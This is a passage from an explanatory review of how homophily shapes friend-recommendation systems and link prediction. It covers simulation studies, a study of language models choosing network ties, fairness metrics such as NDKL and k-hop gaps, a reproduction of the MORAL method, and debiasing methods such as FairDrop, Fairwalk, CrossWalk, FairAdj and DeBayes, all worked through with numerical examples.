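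The Tuenti network resembles the second of Ferrara and colleagues' cases. About 90% of each group's links stayed inside the group, which requires a much stronger preference from a 30% minority than from a 70% majority. This would explain why the minority gained in the Tuenti simulation, a result that seems to conflict with Ferrara and colleagues' findings on networks where both groups are homophilous.

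Fabbri and colleagues also found that it made little difference whether users picked the first suggestion on the list, picked at random, or favoured higher positions. None of these rules let the choice depend on group membership, which determines the outcome in the two-round example. The finding therefore does not show that users' preferences are unimportant.

### When equal exposure does not equalise networks

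A platform could try to stop the loop by showing both groups at equal rates in every list. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a simulated network of 1,000 people with a 35% minority. Majority members started with about 30% more connections on average. People were more likely to connect if they were similar or had common contacts, and those with larger networks received recommendations more often and accepted more of them.

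Without a fairness rule, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure, and its advantage in connections grew from 30% to 60% over 2,500 steps. With the rule, its share of exposure was 66.3%, close to its 65% share of the population. The gap in connections still grew, but more slowly, and minority members ended with only about two more connections on average than without the rule.

A simpler model in the same study helps explain why. Newcomers arrive one at a time, 35% of them from the minority, and each receives recommendations until one leads to a connection. Suppose people accept 70% of same-group recommendations and 30% of cross-group ones, and the platform shows minority members exactly 35% of the time. A majority newcomer then connects to a minority member with probability

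0.35 × 0.3 ÷ (0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.7) = 19%

The probability is 56% for a minority newcomer. Minority members receive 35% of the exposure but 32% of newcomers' connections. Their share of all link-ends, including the newcomers' own, settles at 33.3%, compared with 32.2% without the equal-exposure rule. The share would have to be 35% for the two groups to have equally large networks on average, so the rule closes only about two fifths of the gap.

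Akpinar and colleagues also tried a rule that equalises the expected number of connections people gain from being recommended. In the larger simulation, this brought the majority's share of recommended people who gained a connection to 65.4%, almost exactly its share of the population. But counting both people in each new link, the majority's share was still 68.7%, which implies that about 72% of accepted recommendations had been shown to majority members. The rule balanced who appeared in the lists, but not who saw them or how many suggestions they accepted.

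These results depend on the assumption that people with many connections use recommendations more. Akpinar and colleagues, some of whom worked at LinkedIn, acknowledge that platforms would need to check this, since very well-connected people might stop looking for contacts. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) concludes more broadly that no fairness intervention helps in every system, because an intervention's effect depends on the system's feedback.

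The apparent effect of recommendations can also depend on when it is measured. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) simulated a network that also grows without recommendations, unlike those in Fabbri and Ferrara's simulations. Recommending friends of friends could reduce inequality in the number of ties at first but increase it in the long term, so a short trial could show the opposite of the eventual effect. Some effects lasted after the recommendations stopped, because each recommended tie had created new friends of friends for people to meet on their own.

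### When language models choose the ties

All of these simulations assume a rule for how people choose. In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) instead let language models make the choices. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout to act as new members of a social network, and collected more than a million decisions. In the main experiments, each newcomer saw 50 randomly chosen members and selected three. The prompt gave each member's number of connections and one attribute, such as gender or political orientation. It also gave the newcomer's own value of that attribute. The networks grew from four members to 350.

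When the prompt gave only the number of connections, the models mostly chose the best-connected members. When it included an attribute, all four models favoured similar members on average. Homophily was strongest for political orientation and weakest for gender and education. GPT-4o mini produced assortativity close to 1 for almost every attribute, while Gemini had the lowest average.

The preferences were not always symmetrical. In the gender experiments, about 45% of ties went from a female newcomer to a female member, and about 25% went from a male newcomer to a male member. If newcomers were split evenly by gender, female newcomers chose women about 90% of the time, while male newcomers chose men and women about equally. Women therefore ended up with more connections. Similarly, newcomers without a college degree chose graduates more often than graduates chose them.

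The prompt probably encouraged homophily, because it gave the models only two facts about each candidate and one was the attribute. An agent choosing a partner for a real task would also have information about skills and past work. The four models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026. The study still shows that a network can become segregated without any human choosing a tie, but it does not test the full feedback loop, because the models never learned from the networks they created.

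The loop may also work differently in networks of AI agents. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds fewer reciprocated ties and closed triangles on a social platform for AI agents than in randomised versions of the same network. Triadic closure may therefore amplify homophily less there than it can among people.

### Evidence from real networks

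In *Recommendation Fairness in Social Networks Over Time*, Cao, Helic and colleagues (2024) trained recommenders on successive snapshots of three real networks: emails at the energy company Enron, shared seats on Norwegian company boards, and joint papers in computer science. Women were the minority in all three, but over time their share of the network rose, the share of same-gender links fell, and recommendations came closer to an even split between men and women.

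The improvement mostly reflects the growing number of women, so it is weak evidence that bias tends to correct itself. When Cao and colleagues adjusted for group size, the disparity did not improve in the email and board networks and grew slightly in the computer science network. The study also never added its recommendations to the networks, so it does not test the feedback loop.

*The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) offers more direct evidence by comparing the four weeks before and after Who-to-Follow was introduced in 2010. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Users with fewer than 10,000 followers gained new followers about 15% faster than before, while those with at least 100,000 gained them about 50% faster. These figures group users by popularity, so they do not show how the gains were divided by gender or ethnicity.

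Zhang and colleagues describe public research on real platforms as limited, but some of it suggests that recommendations can reduce homophily. In a 2010 experiment on IBM's internal social network, Daly and colleagues found that several recommenders reduced it. On Flickr and Tumblr, recommended links were more diverse than those users formed on their own.

The feedback loop is hard to measure with ordinary randomised tests because the people in them are connected. If a platform changes one user's recommendations, that user's new ties also change who is a friend of a friend to users in the comparison group. The IBM experiment reduced this problem by assigning each algorithm to a separate group of about 600 people, but it covered only one company's staff.

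## What common fairness measures miss

Studies of link prediction usually report the dyadic parity gap, which compares the predicted link rates of same-group and cross-group pairs. But the same-group rate combines pairs from both groups, so a model can predict links at very different rates within each group without changing the gap.

### Hidden kinds of pair

Suppose a model recommends 500 pairs in the 100-person example network, none of them between two minority members:

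| Kind of pair | Links in the network | Pairs recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Majority–majority | 405 (12.8%) | 425 (13.4%) |
| Minority–minority | 20 (10.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| All same-group pairs | 425 (12.7%) | 425 (12.7%) |
| Cross-group pairs | 75 (4.7%) | 75 (4.7%) |

The gap is 8 points, exactly as in the original network, although every minority–minority pair has vanished.

The equal opportunity gap, which counts only true links, is no better at revealing the bias. If the list includes all 405 majority links and all 75 cross-group links, the model recovers 95% of same-group links and 100% of cross-group links. An auditor might conclude that the model slightly favours cross-group links.

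Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, call this fairness gerrymandering, where an audit hides bias against a subgroup by combining that subgroup with others. The problem gets worse with more groups, because n groups form n(n + 1)/2 kinds of pair. Ten ethnic groups form 55 kinds. The dyadic gap combines the 10 same-group kinds into one category and the 45 mixed kinds into another.

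### The order of the list

The gap also stays the same if the platform reorders its list. Moving all 75 cross-group pairs to the bottom of the 500, where few users would look, would leave both link rates unchanged. Mattos and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of ten pairs that have the same gap and both match the mix of links in a network. One spreads the kinds of pair evenly, while the other puts same-group pairs near the top.

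Some researchers compute the gap from the average scores of the recommended pairs, which hides even more. A list of 499 same-group pairs and one cross-group pair would have a gap of zero if the cross-group pair's score equalled the same-group average.

### A measure that includes order

Mattos and colleagues propose using normalised discounted KL-divergence (NDKL), which compares the mix of pairs with a target mix at every point in the list. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi defined it for LinkedIn searches in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) credits earlier work by Yang and Stoyanovich with the first fairness measures that take order into account, one of which uses the same divergence.

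For the first k pairs in a list, the divergence is

D(k) = the sum, over every kind of pair, of p × ln(p ÷ t)

Here p is the share of that kind among the first k pairs, and t is its target share. If the two mixes are identical, every logarithm is zero, so D(k) is zero. A kind of pair absent from the list adds nothing to the sum.

Mattos and colleagues use the mix of links in the original network as the target. In the example this is 81% majority–majority, 4% minority–minority and 15% cross-group. The list without minority pairs has 85%, 0% and 15%, so its divergence is

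0.85 × ln(0.85 ÷ 0.81) + 0 + 0.15 × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.15) = 0.04

NDKL averages D(k) over the list, giving more weight to the top:

NDKL = (the sum of D(k) ÷ log₂(k + 1), for k from 1 to the length of the list) ÷ Z

The discount for place k is the weight 1 ÷ log₂(k + 1), which is 1 for the first place, 0.5 for the third and 0.11 for the 500th. The normalisation divides by Z, the sum of all the weights, to make the result an average.

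Three lists of 500 pairs from the example have the same parity gap but different values of NDKL:

| List | Dyadic parity gap | NDKL |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own links, with the three kinds spread evenly | 8 points | 0.01 |
| No minority–minority pairs, with the other two kinds spread evenly | 8 points | 0.05 |
| The network's own links, with all cross-group pairs last | 8 points | 0.19 |

Even the first list does not reach zero, because a single pair in first place cannot be 81% majority.

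The second value is surprisingly low for a list that leaves out every minority pair. The divergence averages the logarithms of p ÷ t, weighted by each kind's share of the list, so a missing kind gets no weight. Leaving it out raises the divergence only because other kinds then exceed their target shares, and that excess is small if the missing kind's target share is small. A list that gave minority pairs about 2.7 times their target share, at the expense of majority pairs, would have about the same divergence. If the formula swapped p and t, leaving out a kind would make the divergence infinite.

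Geyik and colleagues also acknowledge that NDKL does not show which group is disadvantaged and that its values are hard to interpret. They recommend reporting skew as well, which is ln(p ÷ t) for one group at one list length. Majority pairs in the list above have a skew of 0.05, so their share is about 5% larger than their target share.

Even among fairness measures that account for ranking order, the choice of measure may change which system appears fairer. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) applied several of these measures to the same systems, and they often gave different results about which system was fairer. Agreement between measures in one experiment often did not hold in another.

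### How MORAL builds a list

Mattos and colleagues also designed a method, MORAL, that keeps a list close to the target mix from the top down. It has three steps:

1. It trains a separate link prediction model for each kind of pair, using only links of that kind.
2. Each model ranks the candidate pairs of its own kind.
3. MORAL merges the three rankings. For each place in the final list, it considers the best remaining pair of each kind, calculates what D(k) would be if it added that pair, and adds the one that gives the lowest value.

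With the example's target, the first two places go to majority pairs. Third place goes to a cross-group pair because that would lower the divergence to 0.14, while another majority pair would leave it at 0.21. The next five places go to majority pairs, the ninth to a minority pair and the tenth to a majority pair.

Mattos and colleagues train separate models because an ordinary graph neural network can give two people from different groups the same embedding if their surroundings in the network look alike. It would then give both the same score as contacts for a third person, even though only one of them belongs to that person's group.

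The merging step doesn't use the models' scores. As long as no ranking runs out of candidates, the target alone determines which kind of pair goes in each place, and the models determine only which pair of that kind is used, so a low NDKL is guaranteed before training starts. A better test of the method is whether the pairs it recommends are true links.

Mattos and colleagues reported that MORAL had the lowest NDKL on each of six datasets, and that between 80% and 100% of its top 1,000 pairs were true links. Their results also include apparent cases of hidden bias. For example, on the credit default data, Graphair, a method that aims to learn fair embeddings, had a parity gap that rounded to zero but an NDKL of 0.67.

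### The reproduction

Oldenburg and colleagues, in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, repeated the main experiments on the same six datasets. They confirmed that NDKL responds to differences that the parity gap misses, and that MORAL achieves a low NDKL with little loss of accuracy. They also found that the released code did not match the paper:

- It computed the target mix from the groups of individual people instead of from the kinds of links.
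- It computed the parity gap using the group of only one person in each pair.
- Its merging step used raw counts where the method calls for shares.
- It did not include NDKL, and the version that Mattos and colleagues later supplied differed from their published formula.

These errors make individual values in the original paper, such as Graphair's 0.67, unreliable. The original also made one competing method look much worse than it was. DetConstSort, a method from LinkedIn that reserves places in the ranking for each group, had almost no true links in its top 1,000 on four datasets. In the reproduction, it was as accurate as MORAL:

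| Dataset | DetConstSort's accuracy, original | DetConstSort's accuracy, reproduction | MORAL's accuracy, reproduction | DetConstSort's NDKL, reproduction | MORAL's NDKL, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Facebook | 0% | 97% | 97% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| German credit | 55% | 95% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NBA | 21% | 75% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pokec-n | 7% | 100% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
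| Pokec-z | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The two methods are equally accurate in the reproduction because both reorder the output of the same three models. MORAL's only advantage is therefore that it follows the target more closely.

To isolate the effect of the merging step, Oldenburg and colleagues compared the models' output before and after it on eight networks: the original six, one of Wikipedia pages and one of airports. The average NDKL fell by 66.9%, from 0.0197 to 0.0065. However, they had chosen false candidate pairs with the same mix as the real links, so the whole pool already had the target mix. Randomly shuffling such a pool would give an NDKL of about 0.02 for the top 1,000, because the first few places vary by chance. The merging step may therefore have removed little more than chance variation in these tests. The task would be harder on a real platform, where most candidates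 are people with no tie and the pool's mix may differ from the target. In the example network, 34% of unlinked pairs are cross-group, compared with 15% of links.

Oldenburg and colleagues also tested MORAL on synthetic networks of 1,000 people, using Espín-Noboa and colleagues' follower model to vary each group's homophily and the minority's size. For most minority sizes, NDKL peaked when about 60% of links were same-group. They suggest audits could start with networks of this kind.

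The peak may simply reflect how evenly the target divides links among the three kinds of pair. The target determines MORAL's sequence and therefore its NDKL, and a more even target is harder to match in the first few places. If each kind of pair had a third of the links, the divergence after one pair would be 1.10, compared with 0.21 in the example. Two of the three kinds are same-group, so an even mix has 67% same-group links, which is close to the observed peak. The result therefore does not establish that ordinary recommenders are most biased at medium homophily.

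Dividing the data into more groups also made the target harder to match. With the credit default data split into up to ten age groups, NDKL rose steadily with the number of kinds of pair, while accuracy stayed at 97% or above.

### Beyond direct contacts

Neither NDKL nor the parity gap measures where in the network a recommended link would go. A model adjusted to recommend more cross-group links will tend to recommend the most likely ones, which are between people who already have contacts in other groups. People in a segregated part of the network may see no change.

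In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey and colleagues address this by comparing groups at each distance, where a distance of k means that the shortest path between two people has k links. For a person v and a group b, they define exposure as

exposure of v to b at distance k = (the sum of v's predicted scores with members of b exactly k steps away) ÷ (the number of people exactly k steps away)

The k-hop gap is the largest difference between two groups in their members' average exposure to the same group. Each person counts equally in the average, so a few people who connect the groups cannot dominate the result.

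If every score is 1, exposure is the share of people at that distance who belong to b, and the gap depends only on the network. In the example, minority members make up 35% of a typical minority member's direct contacts and 8.5% of a typical majority member's, a gap of about 26 points. If links fall at random within each kind of pair, minority members make up about 14% of the people two steps away for both groups, and the gap almost disappears. In a network with separate schools or departments, the gap could persist at much greater distances.

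Marey and colleagues also construct three networks with the same number of links of each kind, so assortativity is identical in all three, and close to zero when the networks are large. But the gap among direct contacts approaches 0, 25 and 50 points in the three networks, depending on who has the cross-group links.

Link prediction models mostly reproduce a network's k-hop gaps, and existing fairness methods do not target these gaps. Marey and colleagues therefore tested a correction that adjusts the scores of node pairs at one chosen distance. The table gives the results for a graph convolutional network on political blogs. Accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a true link above a false one, so guessing would give 50%.

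| Distance corrected | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 89% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 89% | 88% |

Changing the scores in the first row does not affect any recommendation, because people one step apart are already connected. The second row matters most for lists of friends of friends, and correcting it causes by far the largest loss in predictive performance. It also raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.09 to 0.40. The loss from correcting this distance varied between networks, from none on Facebook to 7 percentage points on Pokec and 13 on a citation network.

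### The dispute over the right target

A fairness measure needs a target, and the choice can matter more than the formula. The k-hop gap is zero only if both groups have equal exposure to each group, while NDKL accepts any target. Geyik and colleagues mention the mix in a reference population, a legal requirement and a voluntary commitment as possible sources. For the example network, the two main candidates are:

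| Target | Majority–majority | Minority–minority | Cross-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mix of links | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Equal link rates for all pairs | 64% | 4% | 32% |

A list that copied the network's links would be fair by the first target, with a divergence of 0, but would have a divergence of 0.08 from the second. That is about twice the divergence of the list without minority pairs from the first target.

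The best argument for matching the observed mix is that a platform usually does not know why its users' ties look as they do. Some of the pattern may come from past exclusion, but some reflects support and shared experience that people value. With equal link rates, only 19% of the people recommended to a minority member would be from the minority, compared with 35% of that member's current contacts. Someone who joined to find others with a similar background would have good reason to object. By matching the observed mix, the platform avoids imposing its idea of a good social life, while still ruling out a list more segregated than the network.

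Oldenburg and colleagues describe the goal as avoiding amplification rather than correcting bias, since a low NDKL shows only that the recommendations match the existing network. Even then, the network may become more homophilous once people respond to the recommendations. If users accept same-group suggestions 1.5 times as often as cross-group ones, a list that is 85% same-group will produce new ties that are 89% same-group. To keep the network at 85%, the list would have to be about 79% same-group.

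The best argument for equal link rates starts from evidence that much homophily arises before people can choose. A recommendation lets people who have never met connect, and they can still decline it. The benefits can be substantial when ties lead to jobs. Mattos and colleagues cite research in which white women receive 33% fewer job leads on average, according to some models, and they blame closed male networks. Yet their target would preserve the mix of ties that they describe as harmful.

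Matching the observed mix also preserves differences in how many ties people have. In a matching list of 500 pairs, each majority member appears about 11 times and each minority member fewer than six times. With equal link rates, everyone would appear 10 times on average.

*Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) describes a compromise. To test search systems on Wikipedia articles, the organisers of a research competition averaged the mix among relevant articles with that of the world's population. The same method would give about 24% cross-group pairs in the example, but weighting the two mixes equally is also a value judgement.

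The right target depends on the platform's purpose. The case for equal rates is strongest for professional networks, where a missing contact can keep someone from getting a job and a suggestion is easy to ignore. On any platform, reporting the divergence from both targets would show readers how much of a claimed improvement depends on the choice of target.

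## Methods for reducing the effect of homophily on predictions

Developers can try to make predictions fairer by changing the links a model learns from, the walks that explore those links, the training itself, or the finished predictions. *Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport* similarly sorts methods for link prediction by whether they act before, during or after training. Reordering a finished list, as MORAL does, is one way to act after training.

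A network of five people can illustrate several of the other methods. Alice, Beth and Clara are women who all know one another, and David and Eric are men who know each other. Clara and David have the only link between the genders, so four of the five links connect people of the same gender.

### Removing same-group links

*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) removes links at random during training. Each round of training uses a new copy of the network, which keeps each cross-group link with probability ½ + δ and each same-group link with probability ½ − δ. At δ = 0 the method removes half of all links on average, regardless of group, and at δ = ½ it removes all the same-group links and only those. The paper's tests used δ = 0.25, which keeps about 75% of cross-group links and 25% of same-group links. At this setting, a copy of the five-person network would contain one of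 the four same-group links on average, and the link between Clara and David would appear in about three out of four copies.

Alice knows only women, so she would have no contacts in 56% of the copies. If the method removed half of all links regardless of group, this would happen in 25%. The model still learns from all her links over many rounds, but it has less information about her in each round.

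The right value of δ depends on the network. If same-group pairs are R times as likely to have a link as cross-group pairs, the two rates become equal on average at

δ = (R − 1) ÷ (2 × (R + 1))

In the 100-person example network, R is 2.7, so the link rates would be equal at δ = 0.23, close to the value in the tests. R is only 1.19 in a Facebook network from the University of North Carolina, for which *On Dyadic Fairness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the link rates by gender. The rates there would be equal at δ = 0.04. With δ = 0.25, mixed pairs would be about 2.5 times as likely to have a link as same-gender pairs.

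*FairSIN* (2024) adds information instead of removing it. It gives more weight to data from a person's contacts in other groups, which is meant to neutralise signs of group membership while keeping the rest of the network's information. For example, if Clara has a contact, David, who belongs to another group, the method would give his data more weight in predictions about her.

### Redirecting random walks

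*Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues) changes the walks that Node2Vec uses to learn embeddings. At each step, Fairwalk picks one of the groups represented among the current person's contacts, with equal probability for each group, and then picks a random contact from that group. A walk at Clara therefore moves to David half of the time instead of a third of the time. The first step from Alice doesn't change because she has no male contacts.

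This is a serious limitation in segregated networks. In the 100-person example, about 38% of majority members would have no minority contact if links fell at random within each kind of pair. Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021), in *CrossWalk*, address it by also steering walks towards people near the border between groups. CrossWalk has three steps:

1. It sends short ordinary walks from each person and records how often they visit other groups. This frequency is the person's border score.
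2. It gives contacts in other groups a combined probability of α, and contacts in the person's own group the remaining 1 − α.
3. Within each group of contacts, it divides the probability in proportion to the border score raised to a power p.

With trial walks of two steps, Clara's border score is three times Beth's. The table uses these scores with α = ½ and p = 1.

| Movement of the walk | Ordinary | Fairwalk | CrossWalk |
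|---|---|---|---|
| From Alice to Beth | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| From Alice to Clara | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| From Clara to Alice or Beth | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| From Clara to David | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| From Alice to David in two steps | 17% | 25% | 38% |

CrossWalk can also reduce crossings between groups if α is too low. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that α must be at least the share of a person's contacts who belong to other groups. A typical minority member in the 100-person network has 65% of their contacts in the majority, so α = ½ would make that person's walks cross into the majority less often than before.

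Rahman and colleagues tested Fairwalk on Instagram users in Los Angeles and London. Compared with Node2Vec, it reduced the variance in recommendation rates between kinds of user pair, grouped by gender or race, by 61% to 91%, or 38% to 70% in standard deviation. Precision and recall, which measure how well the recommendations matched real friendships, were always lower. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as a move away from biased growth, but a user looking for existing friends would get worse recommendations.

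Later tests of Fairwalk were less favourable. Li and colleagues found a parity gap of 2.8 points for both Node2Vec and Fairwalk on the North Carolina network. Buyl and De Bie found that on a network of film ratings, Fairwalk narrowed the parity gap between men and women but made gender easier to infer from the embeddings. Fairwalk had no significant effect on a sparse network of co-authors, possibly because many authors had contacts only on their own continent.

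Khajehnejad and colleagues tested CrossWalk on Facebook friendships among 441 students at Rice University, with age as the sensitive attribute. The link rates were 12.6% among older students, 11.0% among younger students and 5.3% between the two groups, close to those in the 100-person example. CrossWalk did more than Fairwalk to reduce differences in link prediction accuracy across these kinds of pairs, with a slight loss of overall accuracy. It also did better than Fairwalk on a Twitter network divided by politics.

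### Reweighting links during training

FairAdj, the method in *On Dyadic Fairness*, changes how much weight a graph neural network gives to each contact. It alternates between improving the model's predictions with these weights fixed and adjusting them to narrow the dyadic parity gap. It cannot create links, and the weights in each person's average must add up to 1.

Suppose a feature is 0 for the three women and 1 for the two men, and each person's average includes their own data. With equal weights, Clara's average over herself, Alice, Beth and David is 0.25, and one round of averaging reduces the difference between the genders' means from 1 to 0.75. If FairAdj raised the weight of the link between Clara and David to one half in both their averages, the difference would fall to 0.58. Even if Clara and David used only each other's data, a difference of 0.17 would remain, because Alice,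 Beth and Eric have no contacts of the other gender.

Li and colleagues derive general limits of this kind. They also prove that the average gap in dot-product scores disappears if both groups have the same average embedding. But groups with equal averages can still have very different shares of the top places in a ranking.

On the North Carolina network, FairAdj reduced the parity gap from 2.2 to 1.5 points and the equal opportunity gap from 7.6 to 2.8. Accuracy, the chance that the model ranks a true link above a false one, fell only from 87.6% to 87.0%. The cost was higher when Spinelli and colleagues compared FairAdj with FairDrop on two citation networks, where the sensitive attribute was a paper's topic:

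| Training | Cora: accuracy | Cora: parity gap | Citeseer: accuracy | Citeseer: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 88.0% | 53.5 points | 86.7% | 42.6 points |
| With half of the links removed at random | 90.1% | 56.4 points | 88.0% | 44.9 points |
| With FairDrop | 90.1% | 52.9 points | 88.4% | 42.6 points |
| FairAdj, weaker setting | 83.0% | 40.7 points | 86.7% | 39.2 points |
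| FairAdj, stronger setting | 79.0% | 32.3 points | 82.5% | 31.0 points |

FairDrop had little effect on the parity gap compared with ordinary training. The difference on Cora was smaller than the variation between runs, and Citeseer showed no difference. Removing links at random improved accuracy nearly as much as FairDrop did, so most of FairDrop's gain came from removing links rather than from choosing which ones. FairAdj narrowed the gap far more, but at the stronger setting it lost 4 to 9 points of accuracy. Some of that loss may have come from the different version of the underlying model that FairAdj used, since the comparison didn't test that version without reweighting. FairAdj also took 16 to 41 seconds to train on Cora, compared with 2 for FairDrop.

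### Hiding the sensitive attribute

Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, that learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the embeddings. Training penalizes the main model when the adversary predicts correctly, so the main model learns embeddings that are useful for the task but contain little information about group membership. A setting controls the size of the penalty.

Buyl and De Bie tested an adversarial method by Bose and Hamilton and found that it hid the attributes well but made link prediction much less accurate. Li and colleagues found that adversarial training could reach smaller parity gaps than FairAdj, but it also greatly reduced accuracy, and its results varied more between runs. They suggest that it can give similar embeddings to people from different groups who have no connection.

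*Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (2021) points out that unbiased embeddings must hide the sensitive attribute, but that hiding it isn't enough to make them good, since random numbers would hide it perfectly and be useless for prediction.

One test can also miss an attribute that another detects. Spinelli and colleagues combined FairDrop with Node2Vec on a network of 4,039 Facebook users. Classifiers given one person's embedding guessed gender correctly about 50% of the time, no better than chance, but a neural network given the embeddings of two linked people guessed correctly 99% of the time. The same person can appear in many links, so the neural network may have partly memorised individuals, but the result still shows the risk of relying on a single test.

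### Using a biased prior

DeBayes, a method by Buyl and De Bie, gives the model the group pattern separately so that the embeddings don't need to store it. The model estimates the probability of a link from the distance between two embeddings and from a prior, which is its estimate without the embeddings. During training, the prior accounts for how many links each person has to each group. In the 100-person network, it would be about 13% for two typical majority members and 5% for a cross-group pair. Because the prior already accounts for the scarcity of cross-group links, training is less likely to place the groups far apart.

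For predictions, DeBayes replaces this prior with one that uses only each person's total number of links. This removes direct information about groups, but not the effect of unequal numbers of links. In the 100-person network, the new prior would be about 12% for a majority pair, 6% for a cross-group pair and 3% for a minority pair. This prior alone would still produce a dyadic parity gap of about 5.5 points, down from the original 8. Buyl and De Bie suggest using only the network's overall link rate in such cases.

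A very detailed prior can also leave nothing for the embeddings to learn. In the five-person network, the number of links each person has to women and to men is enough to work out every link.

In the original test on film ratings, classifiers did only about as well as chance at guessing users' gender, age group and occupation from the embeddings, and the loss of accuracy was limited. On the co-author network, a more flexible classifier could still identify an author's continent. In a later test by Spinelli and colleagues on the same data, a neural network identified the continent 64% of the time with DeBayes and 34% with FairDrop, compared with 20% by chance. DeBayes predicted links more accurately, at 91% against 88% for FairDrop.

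### Constraining the predictions

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks*, try to overcome homophily by adding three constraints to the training of a graph neural network. The work appeared in 2025 under the title *Towards fair graph representation learning by overcoming social homophily*. The method, EAGNN, predicts labels for individuals and uses these constraints:

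- Sufficiency requires the model to learn enough about people in every group to avoid relying on group membership. The term usually means something else in research on fairness, namely that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in every group.
- Independence requires predictions to be unrelated to the sensitive attribute, which implies a group parity gap of zero.
- Separation requires predictions to be unrelated to the attribute among people with the same true label, which implies an equal opportunity gap of zero.

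Independence and separation conflict when the groups' true outcomes differ. Suppose that 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay a loan. Under separation, a lender approves a share t of those who would repay and a share f of those who would default, with t and f the same in both groups. The approval rates are then 0.7t + 0.3f in group A and 0.5t + 0.5f in group B. These are equal only if t = f, which means that approval is unrelated to repayment. A useful model must therefore compromise between the two constraints.

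Zhang and colleagues report that, on three networks, EAGNN scored best on both fairness measures, with competitive accuracy. They define social homophily as the share of links that connect members of the same group, and they chose two networks where it was above 0.8 and one where it was lower. That share depends heavily on group sizes, so the three networks are a weak test of how the method performs at different levels of homophily.

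### Results from 2026

Methods designed for fairness do not consistently outperform ordinary ones in recent comparisons. In the retraining simulation by Perez and colleagues, ordinary Node2Vec did nearly as well as DeBayes and FairDrop, and much better than CrossWalk. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* made its comparison on synthetic networks and found that differences other than assortativity still affected fairness after developers applied corrections.

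Comparisons by a method's inventors also need checking, as *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* showed for MORAL. The tests of FairDrop, FairAdj and DeBayes used different data splits, underlying models and definitions of the gap, so the methods cannot be reliably ranked by their published gains.

### Why the methods can fail

Some same-group ties are useful to people and for prediction. With δ = 0.25, FairDrop would reduce a typical minority member's contacts within the minority from 2 to 0.5 in each copy of the 100-person network. A model trained on those copies could miss the contacts that offer support or shared experience. Not every same-group tie is a source of bias, even though cross-group recommendations can raise the average benefit to users in some economic models.

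A method can also correct for homophily when something else causes most of the gap in predictions between groups. For example, if a lender has incomplete payment records for one group, changing the network's links will not fill in the missing records. In *Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network*, Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and colleagues (2026) emphasise that bias can come from data about individuals as well as from the network's structure.

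*The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) describes work by Cao and colleagues in which promoting cross-group ties could make recommendations fairer in homophilous networks, while promoting same-group ties could do so in heterophilous ones. FairDrop always favours cross-group links, which would be the wrong correction in a heterophilous network because it would make the network even more heterophilous.

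### Fairness without demographic data

FairDrop, Fairwalk, CrossWalk, FairAdj and DeBayes all require data on which groups people belong to. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, note that organisations rarely have complete demographic data because of privacy, legal or regulatory restrictions. Rahman and colleagues had to infer Instagram users' gender and race by running their profile pictures through face recognition software. They kept only users for whom the software's top prediction scored clearly higher than the next, but some of those predictions could still be wrong.

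*Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) proposes using homophily to measure unfairness. If people mostly know members of their own group, worse predictions for one group will cluster in the network. An analyst can look for these clusters without assigning anyone to a group.

A simplified version of the idea works on the five-person network. Suppose a lender approves three of the five people, and an analyst calculates the approval rate among each person and their contacts:

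| People approved | Alice | Beth | Clara | David | Eric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Beth and Clara | 100% | 100% | 75% | 33% | 0% |
| Alice, Clara and Eric | 67% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 50% |

The rates vary widely when the lender approves only the women, and much less when it approves people of both genders. Training a model to reduce this variation would favour approving people of both genders, even if the lender had no data on gender.

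How well the method works depends on how closely the network reflects the groups of interest. In the Facebook friendship data that Marey and colleagues used, assortativity by gender was only 0.06, so a gender gap would be hard to detect from the network. If the network is divided more strongly by school or neighbourhood, the method will mainly reduce differences between schools or neighbourhoods.

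It also raises a privacy problem, because the lender needs to know who its applicants' friends are, including friends who never applied for a loan. A network that is homophilous enough for the method to work can also reveal attributes that people chose not to disclose. The 2023 proposal avoids inferring these attributes, but an organisation that holds the network could. Some fairness methods do so deliberately. Dai and Wang's FairGNN, for example, estimates missing attributes and uses the estimates in adversarial training.

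### What a smaller gap reveals about its cause

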